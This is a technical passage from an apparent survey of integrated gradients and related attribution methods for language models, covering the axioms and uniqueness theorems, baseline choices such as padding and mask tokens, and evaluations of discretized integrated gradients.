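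Sensitivity (a) follows from completeness and the factor x_ij − x′_ij in the formula. This factor makes the score zero for every feature that is the same in the input and the baseline, so if only one feature differs, completeness gives it the whole of F(x) − F(x′). Likewise, if the baseline differs from the text only in the token "junk", the score of "junk" equals its leave-one-out score.

Completeness alone does not imply sensitivity (a), although Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that it does. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) correct this in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noting that attributions could sum to the correct total and still give the credit to a feature that did not change. This correction matters for the uniqueness claims.

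### Other paths, other scores

The proof of completeness works for any reasonably smooth route from the baseline to the input. Write γ(α) for the point on the route at α, and γ_i′(α) for the speed at which feature i is changing there. The score of feature i is then

score of x_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂x_i · γ_i′(α) dα

Sundararajan and colleagues call attributions of this form path methods. On the straight line, the speed is always x_i − x′_i, and the formula becomes integrated gradients. Every path method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance, as long as we choose the path without looking at the model. (Sequential integrated gradients uses a separate path for each token, so a later section checks it against the axioms.)

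The path strongly affects the scores. The table shows the scores of words 1 and 2 in the two toy models, with both words absent in the baseline and both present in the input.

| Path | Product model | Capped-sum model |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 first, then word 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Word 2 first, then word 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Curve with x2 = x1² | (0.33, 0.67) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| Straight line | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

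In the product model, the word added last gets all the credit, because the output stays at zero while either word is missing. In the capped sum, the word added first gets all the credit. Lerma and Lucas illustrate the product model by drawing the path inside a square with sides of length 1. The score of word 1 is the area under the path, and the score of word 2 is the area above it. The two areas always add up to 1, but their sizes depend on the path.

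### Two claims of uniqueness

To defend their choice of the straight line, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that any attribution method with four of the properties above (completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance) must be a path method, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

The claim about path methods relies on a theorem about cost sharing that Eric Friedman published in 2004. In a cost-sharing problem, participants each demand some amount of a service and must divide the total cost, which is a function of all their demands. This looks just like attribution with a baseline of zero, where the demands are the features and the total cost is the output. Integrated gradients is the same method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for this problem in 1974. It charges each participant their demand multiplied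 by the average marginal cost of that demand, taken as all the demands grow together from zero to their full size.

The argument for the straight line uses symmetry. Suppose two features share a starting value and an ending value, but x1 is ahead of x2 on some stretch of the path. We can then construct a function that treats the two features alike, behaves like the product model on that stretch, and is constant everywhere else. x2 gets the larger score, as it does on the curve in the table, so the path method violates symmetry.

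### Where the claims fail

Friedman's theorem does not apply to neural networks because, as Lundstrom and colleagues explain, it assumes that higher demands never lower the cost and that nobody's share is negative. A word can lower a language model's output, and attributions need negative scores to record this. Dropping the assumption about shares also allows non-monotone paths, on which a feature can reverse direction, but Friedman's theorem covers only averages of monotone paths.

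Their counterexample uses the product model with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), where only word 1 is present. The output is 0 at both ends. The path adds word 2, then adds word 1, then removes word 2. Adding word 1 while word 2 is present raises the output by 1, and removing word 2 lowers it by 1, so the scores are (1, −1). This method satisfies all four axioms in the claim, but it gives word 2 a score of −1 even though word 2 is in neither the text nor the baseline. Any monotone path would give (0, 0).

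Changing the function slightly shows how bad such scores can be. Let word 1 be "good", word 2 be "not", and the output be x1 · (1 − x2), so that "good" counts only when "not" is absent. A text containing only "good" has output 1. On the same path, adding "good" has no effect because "not" is already there, and removing "not" then raises the output to 1. So "good" gets 0 and "not", which isn't in the text, gets 1. These scores sum to the change in output but violate sensitivity (a).

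Lundstrom and colleagues also consider a path that goes around the edge of the square n times before it takes the diagonal. For the product model with both words present, this gives scores of 1/2 + n and 1/2 − n. With five circuits, the scores are 5.5 and −4.5, which still add up to 1. The four axioms therefore put no limit on how large individual scores can be. When the paper appeared, it was an open question whether every method that satisfies the axioms must be an average over paths, including paths that double back.

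The claim about symmetry has a different gap. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the axiom makes a demand only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. In all other cases the path can bend freely. Their own example is a curve that can double back when the features are far apart. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give one that never does:

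γ_i(α) = x′_i + (x_i − x′_i) · α^((x_i − x′_i)²)

If every feature moves the same distance, all the exponents are equal and the path is straight. Otherwise it curves. For example, the function x1 · x2 has an output of 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5). With a baseline of (0, 0), the straight path gives each feature a score of 0.25, while the curved path gives x1 a score of 0.4 and x2 a score of 0.1. Both methods satisfy every axiom from the 2017 paper.

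Lerma and Lucas call their example artificial and see no reason to give up straight lines because of it. But other researchers have proposed curved paths for practical reasons. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise in image attributions. It proves that this method preserves symmetry, because interchangeable features keep equal values along the whole path. But since the path depends on the model, the sum of two models may get a different path from either of them, so linearity is no longer guaranteed.

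For text, the symmetry axiom is an even weaker reason to prefer one path, because it seldom applies to language models. Their output depends on word order, so even the two copies of "very" in "very, very good" are usually not interchangeable.

### The repaired theorems

The claim about path methods omits a condition that Lundstrom and colleagues call non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. This rules out paths that double back. The methods that satisfy this condition along with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are exactly the averages of monotone path methods.

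A condition on non-decreasing functions can also determine the scores of other functions, because any function with bounded slopes becomes non-decreasing if we add a steep enough linear function. Friedman's theorem applies to both the sum and the linear function, so by linearity we can subtract the linear function's scores from the sum's to get the scores of the original function. The result covers smooth functions and extends to ReLU networks if the paths spend almost no time on the kinks.

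Lundstrom and Razaviyayn single out the straight line by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when we change the units of a feature and adjust the model to match. For example, a model that takes temperatures in Fahrenheit should get the same scores after conversion to Celsius. For an embedding, the equivalent change is to multiply one coordinate by 10 and divide the weights applied to it by 10.

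Requiring affine scale invariance as well closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline, we can shift and rescale each one so that its baseline is 0 and its input is 1. All the features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry applies to every pair and forces the path to be straight. Changing back to the original units stretches the path but keeps it straight. Among methods that use a single monotone path, integrated gradients is therefore the only one that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

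Three other theorems in the same paper single out integrated gradients among all attribution methods with a baseline, without assuming a path in advance.

| Conditions | Main extra requirement |
|---|---|
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, scores are proportional to the features' values (for a zero baseline) |
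| Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity | If one model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as another model is in some feature, the first feature's score per unit of change is at least as high |
| A rule for products of powers, continuity | Each feature's share is proportional to its exponent, and the scores of ever better polynomial approximations approach those of the function |

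The symmetric monotonicity theorem needs an extra or modified condition for networks with ReLUs, and the theorem about powers holds only for smooth functions that power series can represent.

These theorems are correct, but they are only as persuasive as their extra conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. It suits investors who put different amounts of money into a project. The numbers in an embedding are not amounts of anything, so there is no obvious reason to give a coordinate with a value of 3 three times the credit of one with a value of 1. The condition on units is easier to accept, because it only requires that an arbitrary change of scale not affect the scores.

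### The comparison with Shapley values

The theorem about a single path does not cover Shapley values, a well-known competitor that also comes from the theory of cost sharing. This method switches the features from baseline to real values one at a time, records the change that each one causes, and averages the results over all possible orders. Each order is a staircase path like those in the first two rows of the table of paths, so the Shapley value averages over n! paths for n features. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that it satisfies all the axioms of the 2017 paper, including symmetry.

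Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. At every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input, x1 is smaller than x2, so the output equals x1 and does not depend on x2. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1, 0). Shapley values are computed by changing the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time. The output stays at 0 until both have changed, so the second feature gets the full credit of 1. Each feature comes second in half of the orders, and averaging over the orders gives (1/2, 1/2).

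Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The answer is x1 if we ask which feature limits the output, because raising or slightly lowering x2 changes nothing, and both if we ask which features the output needs. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer crediting both. They object that one of DeepLIFT's rules, which also gives all the credit to the smaller input, can hide that both are relevant, so they added another rule designed to come closer to Shapley values.

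Integrated gradients is also unstable in this example. At (1, 1.01) its scores are (1, 0), and at (1, 0.99) they are (0, 0.99), so a change of 0.02 in x2 moves all the credit from the first feature to the second. The Shapley values only change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.495, 0.495). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be this unstable when a network contains ReLUs or maximum functions. They also show that the scores cannot jump if the gradient changes smoothly. The scores then change at a rate of at most M + ½ · d · L, where M is the largest slope in the feature's direction, d is the width of the feature's range, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change.

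Lundstrom and Razaviyayn offer an example in favour of integrated gradients. The function x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 2), has an output of 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101 and x2 a share of 1/101, in proportion to how many times each appears in the product. Shapley values give each of them half, because the output is 0 unless both are present. They call the equal split naive, but it seems reasonable if the only question is whether each input was present, as it often is for tokens.

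The methods differ more clearly in how much computation they need. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of present and absent tokens, which for a 20-token review means 2²⁰, or about a million, runs. Sampling some of the orders in which tokens can be added reduces this, although each order still needs about one run per token. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspected that a mixture of real and baseline features might be unlike anything in the training data. The same doubt applies to the points on a straight line between embeddings, so it doesn't favour either method without further evidence.

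### What the axioms leave open

Both methods give each word 1/2 in both toy models. In each model the two words are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores. The output rises by 1, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. Any method that satisfies both axioms, whatever path it uses, must therefore give the same scores when both words are needed as when either word suffices. To tell the two cases apart, we need something in addition to these scores, such as a separate score for the pair or the leave-one-out scores.

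Completeness also constrains only the sum of the scores. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) shows a photograph of a flower that an image classifier labelled correctly both before and after a small, deliberately chosen distortion. Only one of the 1,000 pixels with the highest integrated-gradients scores stayed in the top 1,000 after the distortion. Special training raised the overlap on this image to about 600 pixels. This is a worst case for one picture, and the instability may come more from the model's gradients than from the method. Still, it shows that scores can satisfy completeness on two nearly identical images and be highest on almost entirely different pixels.

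Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and note that in cost sharing no method can have every desirable property. (A later section covers similar impossibility results for model explanations.) They see the special conditions in each theorem as a guide to where integrated gradients is a good choice. That seems a better use of the axioms than treating them as proof that the scores are faithful, since none of the axioms requires the points on the path to resemble anything the model was trained on.

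The axioms also don't tell us which baseline to choose. In the product model with both words present, a baseline with both absent gives each word 1/2. If the baseline already contains word 1, that word gets 0 and word 2 gets 1. Both attributions satisfy every axiom in this section. The user has to decide whether to explain the effect of adding both words or the effect of adding word 2 when word 1 is already there.

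## What should stand for an absent token?

Attribution scores compare the real text with a baseline, so changing the baseline changes what the scores measure. In a simple additive classifier, for example, the logit for negative sentiment is the sum of the tokens' contributions. Each contribution is a weighted sum of the entries in the token's embedding, with the same weights for every token. In "junk food cinema", "junk" contributes 3, "food" 0.5 and "cinema" −0.5, so the logit is 3. For this model, integrated gradients gives each token its own contribution minus that of the baseline token in its place.

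| Contribution of the baseline token | "junk" | "food" | "cinema" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

Both sets of scores satisfy completeness. With the baseline token that contributes 1, every score drops by 1, so the ranking stays the same. But "food" now counts against a negative verdict, because it contributes less than the baseline token. The scores now sum to 0 because three of these baseline tokens produce the same logit as the real text.

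### Zero vectors

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero, because users can then read the scores as shares of the output. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal. For example, someone could distort a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a classifier gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If this picture were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, the attribution would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, and Sundararajan and colleagues lean towards black because it may show edges more cleanly. However, with a black baseline, the factor x_ij − x′_ij gives every black pixel a score of 0, even if the classifier recognised a cat by its black fur.

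"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends the all-zero embedding as the baseline for text. No token has this embedding, so unlike a black image, it is not a valid input. The paper argues that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. The paper gives no measurements to support this.

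The argument also assumes that an embedding's length matters to the model, but many current networks reduce its effect by rescaling vectors. BERT adds a vector for the token's position to the embedding and rescales the sum to a standard size. A zero embedding therefore reaches the first layer as a full-sized vector that encodes little more than a position. Llama adds no position vector at this stage, but it also rescales each token's vector before the first attention step, so halving an embedding's length barely changes what attention receives. Most of the change happens as the embedding gets close to zero. This may have contributed to the large completeness errors that Achara and colleagues found with an all-zero baseline.

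### The padding token and the mask token

Software normally masks padded positions, so training does little to shape the padding token's embedding. When the padding token is the baseline, the network processes it like any other token.

Enguehard objects that an untrained embedding could happen to be very close to some words and far from others. His example is a padding embedding of all zeros, so the objection also applies to the zero vector. Suppose that in the toy models the baseline embedding lies halfway to word 1 but has nothing in common with word 2, so the path starts at (0.5, 0) instead of (0, 0). The scores change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.25, 0.75) in the product model and to (0.17, 0.33) in the capped-sum model. The two words play the same role in each model, and word 1 scores lower only because it started closer to its real value.

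Enguehard therefore prefers the mask token. He argues that its embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word, because the token replaced words of every kind when BERT and related models were trained. He does not report measuring these distances. A better reason to use the mask token may be that these models were trained on text that contains it.

Enguehard himself raises the objection that a baseline should be uninformative, whereas a trained token has a meaning. BERT has learned to treat the mask token as a missing word to be identified from context. If we mask "junk" in the junk-food review, the network may well infer an insult from "greasiest", so we would partly be comparing "junk" with another insult. Integrated gradients also masks all the words at once. BERT's original training hid only about 15 per cent of the tokens at a time, so a text of only masks is unfamiliar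 to it too.

Enguehard's experiments suggest that the mask token is still the better choice for integrated gradients. He used three models on three collections of film reviews: SST2 (single sentences), IMDB (whole reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes (short excerpts). The table shows comprehensiveness for the top 20 per cent of tokens, with the value for the padding token first in each cell and the value for the mask token second.

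| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.227 → 0.405 | 0.235 → 0.345 |
| IMDB | 0.186 → 0.534 | 0.169 → 0.441 | 0.117 → 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 → 0.341 | 0.151 → 0.354 | 0.201 → 0.307 |

Comprehensiveness rose in all nine cases and nearly tripled for DistilBERT on IMDB. Sufficiency also improved in all nine, though the difference was negligible for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.414 against 0.410).

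A deletion test also has to make tokens absent, so changing the baseline token could alter the test as well as the attribution scores. Gradient times input is a useful control because its formula doesn't use the padding or mask token. Its comprehensiveness differed by less than 0.01 between the two sets of experiments, so the gains for integrated gradients seem real. Its log-odds changed from −0.454 with padding to −0.263 with masks for BERT on SST2. The log-odds test probably replaced words with whichever token was the baseline, which makes log-odds unsuitable for comparing the two baselines.

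These results come from sentiment classifiers built on models trained with mask tokens. They don't show why the mask token helped, because changing the baseline moves both the start of the path and every intermediate point. The results for sequential integrated gradients, which keeps the other words in place, usually differed much less between the two tokens.

### Models without a mask token

Most current chat models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the tokens before it. Their training does not normally hide words inside a text, so they need no token to represent a hidden word. For GPT-2, an early decoder-only model, Enguehard recommends the padding token. Some models have no padding token either, and users often use the end-of-text token instead. This token is trained, but it means that the text is over, so a prompt made up of end-of-text tokens still carries a signal.

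Anyone applying these methods also has to decide which tokens to replace. Chat models receive messages in a template whose special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. If the baseline replaces these too, the scores also reflect the difference between a conversation and a string of filler. Keeping them limits the comparison to what the user wrote. Sundararajan and colleagues' translation baseline was an early example of this approach and kept the start and end markers.

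Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, used such a structure-preserving baseline for models that accept both text and images. They asked the models to rate how concrete a word is or how easily it evokes a mental image, sometimes with an accompanying picture. They then used integrated gradients to compare the attribution to the text with the attribution to the picture. The baseline kept the template and special tokens, replaced the user's text with padding (or the end marker if there was no padding token), and replaced the picture with a black image.

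This baseline removes the instructions along with the word to be rated. The prompts told the model to reply with only a number, and the target was the logit of the next token it predicted. Without the instructions, the model would be unlikely to produce a number, so the instructions may receive a large part of the attribution. Someone who wants to know why "justice" got a 2 should keep the instructions and replace only "justice".

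The division of attribution between text and picture also depends on two unrelated baseline choices, padding for the text and black for the picture. A different filler for the text could change its share even if the picture stayed the same. Jiang and colleagues used this baseline in a case study with only 8 integration steps and did not compare it with others, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact proportions.

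### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models have a mask token and use it much more fully in training than BERT did. To generate an answer, these models start with masks in its place and fill them in over a series of steps. During training, the software picks a noise level t between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability t, and the model learns to restore the originals. At t = 1 every token is masked, so the training includes fully masked text.

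In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) base their approach to attribution on the requirement that training include the altered inputs an attribution uses. They argue that zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks take a model outside the data it learned from, so the change in output may show how the model extrapolates and little about what the missing token did. They built Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and describe its mask token as a "trained absence baseline".

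An input token's leave-one-out score is the change in an output token's logit when the mask token replaces that input token. A well-trained mask token makes this comparison more trustworthy, but both words in the capped-sum model would still score 0.

Their solution also requires the ability to train the model. Madsen and colleagues note that earlier work had added masking during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which would require far less computation than training from scratch. Neither option helps someone who has to explain a finished decoder-only model.

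Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, apply integrated gradients itself to a diffusion model. Their method, Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients, explains one step of the generation at a time. The target is usually the summed log-probability of the answer tokens that the model has filled in so far. The baseline masks the whole prompt but leaves those answer tokens in place. The method runs the network on both versions, records the activations (the internal values) at a chosen layer, and integrates gradients along the straight line between the two sets of activations. By completeness,

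sum of scores = F(prompt, answer so far) − F(masked prompt, answer so far)

The scores therefore divide up what the prompt adds when the partial answer is already present. If the partial answer alone makes the next token likely, that total is small, even if the prompt determined the partial answer several steps earlier. Masking both the prompt and the partial answer in the baseline would measure their joint effect.

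The prompt tokens' scores alone may not add up to the whole difference either. At the embeddings, the answer tokens are the same in both versions, so they would score 0. Deeper in the network, their activations contain information from the prompt, so their positions receive part of the total.

Aswal and Hudelot confirmed completeness to within their tolerance on one example, at 72 combinations of layer and generation step, using 1,000 integration steps. Their main analyses used 12 integration steps, so the check is weak evidence about the numerical error in those analyses. They tested the method on one model, a 355-million-parameter adaptation of GPT-2, and describe its results as hypotheses to test by intervening on the network.

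### Does the output at the baseline have to be near zero?

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject the 2017 recommendation that the baseline's output be near zero. They work with DETR, a network that finds objects in images and outputs class scores and box coordinates for each object. DETR outputs boxes even for a black image, and they consider it almost impossible to find an input that brings a chosen output to zero. They think the recommendation looked workable in 2017 because the main application was image classification, where the softmax pushes most class probabilities close to zero.

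Cui and Fan argue that users may choose any input as the baseline, but should look only at the original input when choosing it. In their view, the scores explain the difference between two outputs in terms of the difference between two inputs, so users must not treat them as an explanation of the output itself. They also criticise methods that set the activations of an intermediate layer to zero, because nobody can say which input, if any, would produce those activations. Aswal and Hudelot avoid this problem by computing their baseline activations from an actual masked prompt.

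Cui and Fan experiment only on images, but the criticism of the rule applies at least as well to text. The probabilities of a two-class sentiment classifier add up to 1, so no baseline can bring both near zero. An output of 0.5 for each class would be a more natural neutral point. A log-probability is zero only when the model is certain of the token, which is the opposite of what a baseline should achieve.

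Their advice is less helpful for choosing between baselines. They propose judging attributions by the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. With exact integration, this gap is zero for every baseline, including the distorted microscope, so users need another reason for their choice, such as interest in a specific comparison or evidence that the model handles the baseline sensibly.

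### Checking a baseline in practice

The scores should be reported with the model's output on the baseline, which takes one extra run to compute. If the model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative and gives the baseline 0.5, the scores divide a rise of 0.45 among the tokens. If the baseline already gets 0.9, they divide only 0.05, and highlighting that rescales the scores to fill the colour range will hide how small that rise is. For a generative model, it also helps to check which next tokens the model considers likely after the baseline prompt. A baseline that already favours the target token is a poor choice for finding out why the model produced it.

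The rankings and signs of the scores are also worth comparing across two or three baselines. A rank correlation alone would miss the change in the additive classifier, where "food" went from positive to negative but the order of the tokens stayed the same. The baselines should differ substantially. If a model's padding embedding is close to zero, for example, similar scores from the padding and zero baselines are no evidence of robustness. For a decoder-only model, comparing padding with a neutral text of the same length in tokens might be more informative.

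If the same few tokens score highest with every baseline, the choice of baseline matters little for the conclusion. If they don't, each set of scores may still be correct for its own baseline, and the user has to say which comparison they mean. Averaging the scores over several baselines gives one set that sums to the real output minus the average baseline output. But the average can hide a disagreement, because a token's positive score against one baseline can cancel its negative score against another.

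## Does it matter that the path runs through inputs that are not text?

Most inputs on the straight line never occur in a language model's ordinary use, and critics object to this for two reasons. First, individual tokens pass through points that are not the embedding of any word, such as the point halfway between the embeddings of "junk" and the padding token. Second, integrated gradients moves all the token embeddings away from the baseline together, so the intermediate inputs may amount to a sentence with a different meaning, or with none.

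A path that stays close to real words can still lose the original sentence. If every token in "junk food cinema" moved to a similar word, the path might pass through "trash meal film", which consists of real words but is no longer the review. Fading in only "junk" while leaving "food cinema" unchanged would keep most of the sentence, but the path would still pass through points that are not words. Discretized integrated gradients is designed to keep the points close to words, while sequential integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, keeps the rest of the sentence fixed.

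Inputs that are not text can affect the scores. The product model, x1 · x2, and a variant, x1 · x2², give the same output for every text, because a word is either present or absent and so x1 and x2 are always 0 or 1. On the straight line to (1, 1), the variant's slopes are α² for word 1 and 2α² for word 2, which average 1/3 and 2/3. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1/3, 2/3) for the variant and (1/2, 1/2) for the product model. The difference comes entirely from inputs that no text can produce. Implementation invariance doesn't rule it out, because that axiom only covers networks that agree on every input, including those between words. Leave-one-out gives (1, 1) for both models, because it only removes whole words.

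It is an empirical question whether trained language models behave oddly enough between words for this to matter.

### How discretized integrated gradients builds its path

Sanyal and Ren argue that a model learns to work with the embeddings of real words, so its gradients elsewhere may not reflect how it treats text. They measure how far a path strays from words by its word-approximation error. For m points w^1, …, w^m on the path of one token, and a vocabulary V, this is the average distance to the nearest word:

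WAE = (1/m) Σ_k min_{v ∈ V} distance(w^k, v)

The error of a sentence is the average over its tokens. Using real words as the intermediate points would bring it to zero, but Sanyal and Ren also require the path to be monotonic: each coordinate may move from its baseline value towards its real value, but never back. Real words rarely satisfy this in every coordinate, so the method picks a word and then adjusts it. It works backwards from the real token to the baseline:

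1. Find the nearest neighbours of the token's embedding in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor.
3. Keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current value and the baseline value. Replace every other coordinate with the current value moved 1/m of the way to the baseline.
4. Use the corrected anchor as the next point on the path, and start the next search from the anchor.
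5. Repeat until the path has m points, then compute the gradient at each one.

Each gradient is multiplied by the step to the next point instead of by an equal share of the whole distance:

score of token i ≈ Σ_j Σ_k (x_ij^(k+1) − x_ij^k) × ∂F(x^k)/∂x_ij

If the points are evenly spaced on the straight line, this becomes ordinary integrated gradients. All the tokens still change together at each step, so the method does nothing to preserve the meaning of the sentence.

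Sanyal and Ren propose two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy picks the neighbour that moves least when corrected, and MaxCount picks the one with the most coordinates that need no correction. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the real word is at (1, 0.8), the baseline is at (0, 0), and m is 10. Neighbour A is at (0.7, 0.9). Its first coordinate is within range, but its second is too high and becomes 0.8 − 0.08 = 0.72, so A moves by 0.18. Neighbour B is at (1.02, 0.82), which is slightly too high in both coordinates, so it moves by about 0.16 to (0.9, 0.72). Greedy chooses B because it moves less, while MaxCount chooses A because one of its coordinates needs no correction.

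The method makes numerical accuracy harder to achieve. Extra points make the line denser in integrated gradients, but here they make the path longer, because each one adds a hop to a neighbour. For DistilBERT on SST2, going from 10 to 300 points reduced the average completeness error of integrated gradients from 8.1 to 0.7 per cent, but raised that of the discretized version from 2.3 to 11.0 per cent. Sanyal and Ren reduce this error by inserting midpoints between neighbouring points of a finished path. Three rounds of this lowered the error at 30 points from 4.9 to 1.9 per cent. Log-odds worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181, so a little of the method's advantage may have come from numerical error. They were still better than the −0.950 of integrated gradients.

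### Did staying close to words help?

Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three collections of film reviews, using the padding token as the baseline. They report that their method did best in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST2, Greedy reduced the word-approximation error from 0.344 to 0.229 and raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310. The two methods did equally well when the test removed only the top 5 per cent of tokens, and the gap grew as it removed more.

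The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where Greedy brought the path closer to words (0.484 against 0.708) but comprehensiveness fell from 0.226 to 0.198. The discretized versions also did not always lead, since plain gradient times input had better sufficiency than either of them for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes (0.398 against 0.416 for Greedy).

For BERT, the paths closest to words did not do best, as they should have if closeness were the reason for the improvement. On SST2, MaxCount's path had a lower word-approximation error than Greedy's (0.173 against 0.249), but Greedy had the higher comprehensiveness (0.292 against 0.272). The same thing happened on the other two datasets. Sanyal and Ren also correlated word-approximation error with log-odds, where a positive correlation would support their explanation. The nine correlations ranged from −0.68 to 1.00 and averaged 0.32, but each is based on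 just three values (one for integrated gradients and one for each search rule), so they are very weak evidence either way.

Sanyal and Ren tested a version of their method that chose each anchor at random from the entire vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, log-odds was −0.446 for integrated gradients, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best version of the full method. Random anchors achieved about 90 per cent of the gain there and about 65 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes. They take this as evidence that being near any word helps. But they report only log-odds for the random paths, not their distance from words, and correcting a random word may move it a long way. It is also possible that almost any detour from the straight line to the padding token would have helped.

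They also showed people sentences with the model's prediction and asked them to rank three highlightings of each sentence by how well they justified that prediction. The highlightings came from the discretized method, integrated gradients and GradientShap, a related gradient method. The study used 50 sentences from each of two datasets, and on both, people ranked the discretized method significantly better than integrated gradients. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this measures plausibility, so it cannot show that the gradients had become more faithful to the model.

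### Spacing the points evenly

In the search for anchors, only the correction step pulls the path towards the baseline. The path may therefore move among the neighbours of the original word and then cover most of the distance in one final jump, with a single gradient representing the whole jump. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) try to prevent this by placing evenly spaced points on the straight line and then looking for an anchor near each one. They use the same two search rules and the same correction, so the path bends towards words but stays near the line.

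They report that this reduced the completeness error. For BERT, the median fell from 110 per cent with the original discretized method to 15 per cent on IMDB, and from 44 to 26 per cent on SST2. These are still large errors. Their figures for the original method are much higher than Sanyal and Ren's, so the two papers may calculate the percentage differently.

The uniform version had higher comprehensiveness than the original in nearly every test and tied with it for BERT on SST2. Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested question answering, where BERT marks the start and end of an answer in a passage. When they masked the top half of the tokens, comprehensiveness for the start position was 0.742 for the uniform version, 0.732 for integrated gradients and 0.724 for the original discretized method, which was meant to improve on the straight-line path of integrated gradients.

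But Sinha Roy and Kundu also changed the baseline from the padding token to the mask token, and did not test this change separately from the change of path. Their SST2 figures for integrated gradients are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with the padding token. The last column of the following table gives the comprehensiveness Enguehard measured for ordinary integrated gradients with the mask token.

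| Dataset and model | Integrated gradients, as reported by Sinha Roy and Kundu | Uniform discretized version, mask baseline | Integrated gradients, mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
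| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

In all six rows, the straight line with a mask baseline did better than the bent path with a mask baseline. The results come from two papers that used different samples of IMDB reviews, so the exact gaps mean little. Still, the new baseline could account for the whole improvement. At 30 steps, the bent path also took six times as long as integrated gradients, while the original discretized method took twice as long.

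### The mask token reverses the result

Enguehard compared integrated gradients with the Greedy version of the discretized method, using both padding and the mask token as baselines. For BERT on SST2 with padding, the discretized method had a comprehensiveness of 0.292 and integrated gradients had 0.235. With the mask token, the discretized method had 0.287 and integrated gradients had 0.345. Each cell of the next table gives the discretized method's lead over integrated gradients, first with padding and then with the mask token.

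| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | +0.059 → −0.061 | +0.022 → −0.142 | +0.057 → −0.058 |
| IMDB | +0.111 → −0.230 | +0.018 → −0.255 | +0.075 → −0.095 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | +0.049 → −0.068 | +0.002 → −0.131 | +0.066 → −0.014 |

The discretized version went from ahead to behind in all nine combinations. Across all three measures, it won 25 of 27 comparisons with padding and lost 26 of 27 with masks.

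The straight line to the mask token also passes through points between word embeddings. If those points were the main reason integrated gradients did poorly with padding, it should have done poorly with masks too. Enguehard concludes that the improvement with masks seems to undermine the idea that the points between words matter much for explaining a language model.

That conclusion is reasonable for these classifiers, but the discretized method may instead have failed because it is bad at reaching the mask token. If the mask embedding lies far from ordinary words, a chain of neighbours will not get near it, and the last jump will be long. Enguehard does not report the word-approximation error or the completeness error of the discretized paths with masks, so we can't tell whether they stayed close to words and still failed, or failed because the integral was inaccurate. The reversal does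 show that the choice between these two baselines had a larger effect than the choice between these two paths.

### Does the path have to be monotonic?

Sanyal and Ren correct their anchors because they believe that the sum over points only approximates the integral if the path is monotonic. Enguehard disputes this. The sum is an approximation of a Riemann–Stieltjes integral, a generalisation of the ordinary integral in which a quantity is added up along the changes in another function:

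∫ f dg ≈ Σ_k f(g(c_k)) × [g(t_(k+1)) − g(t_k)]

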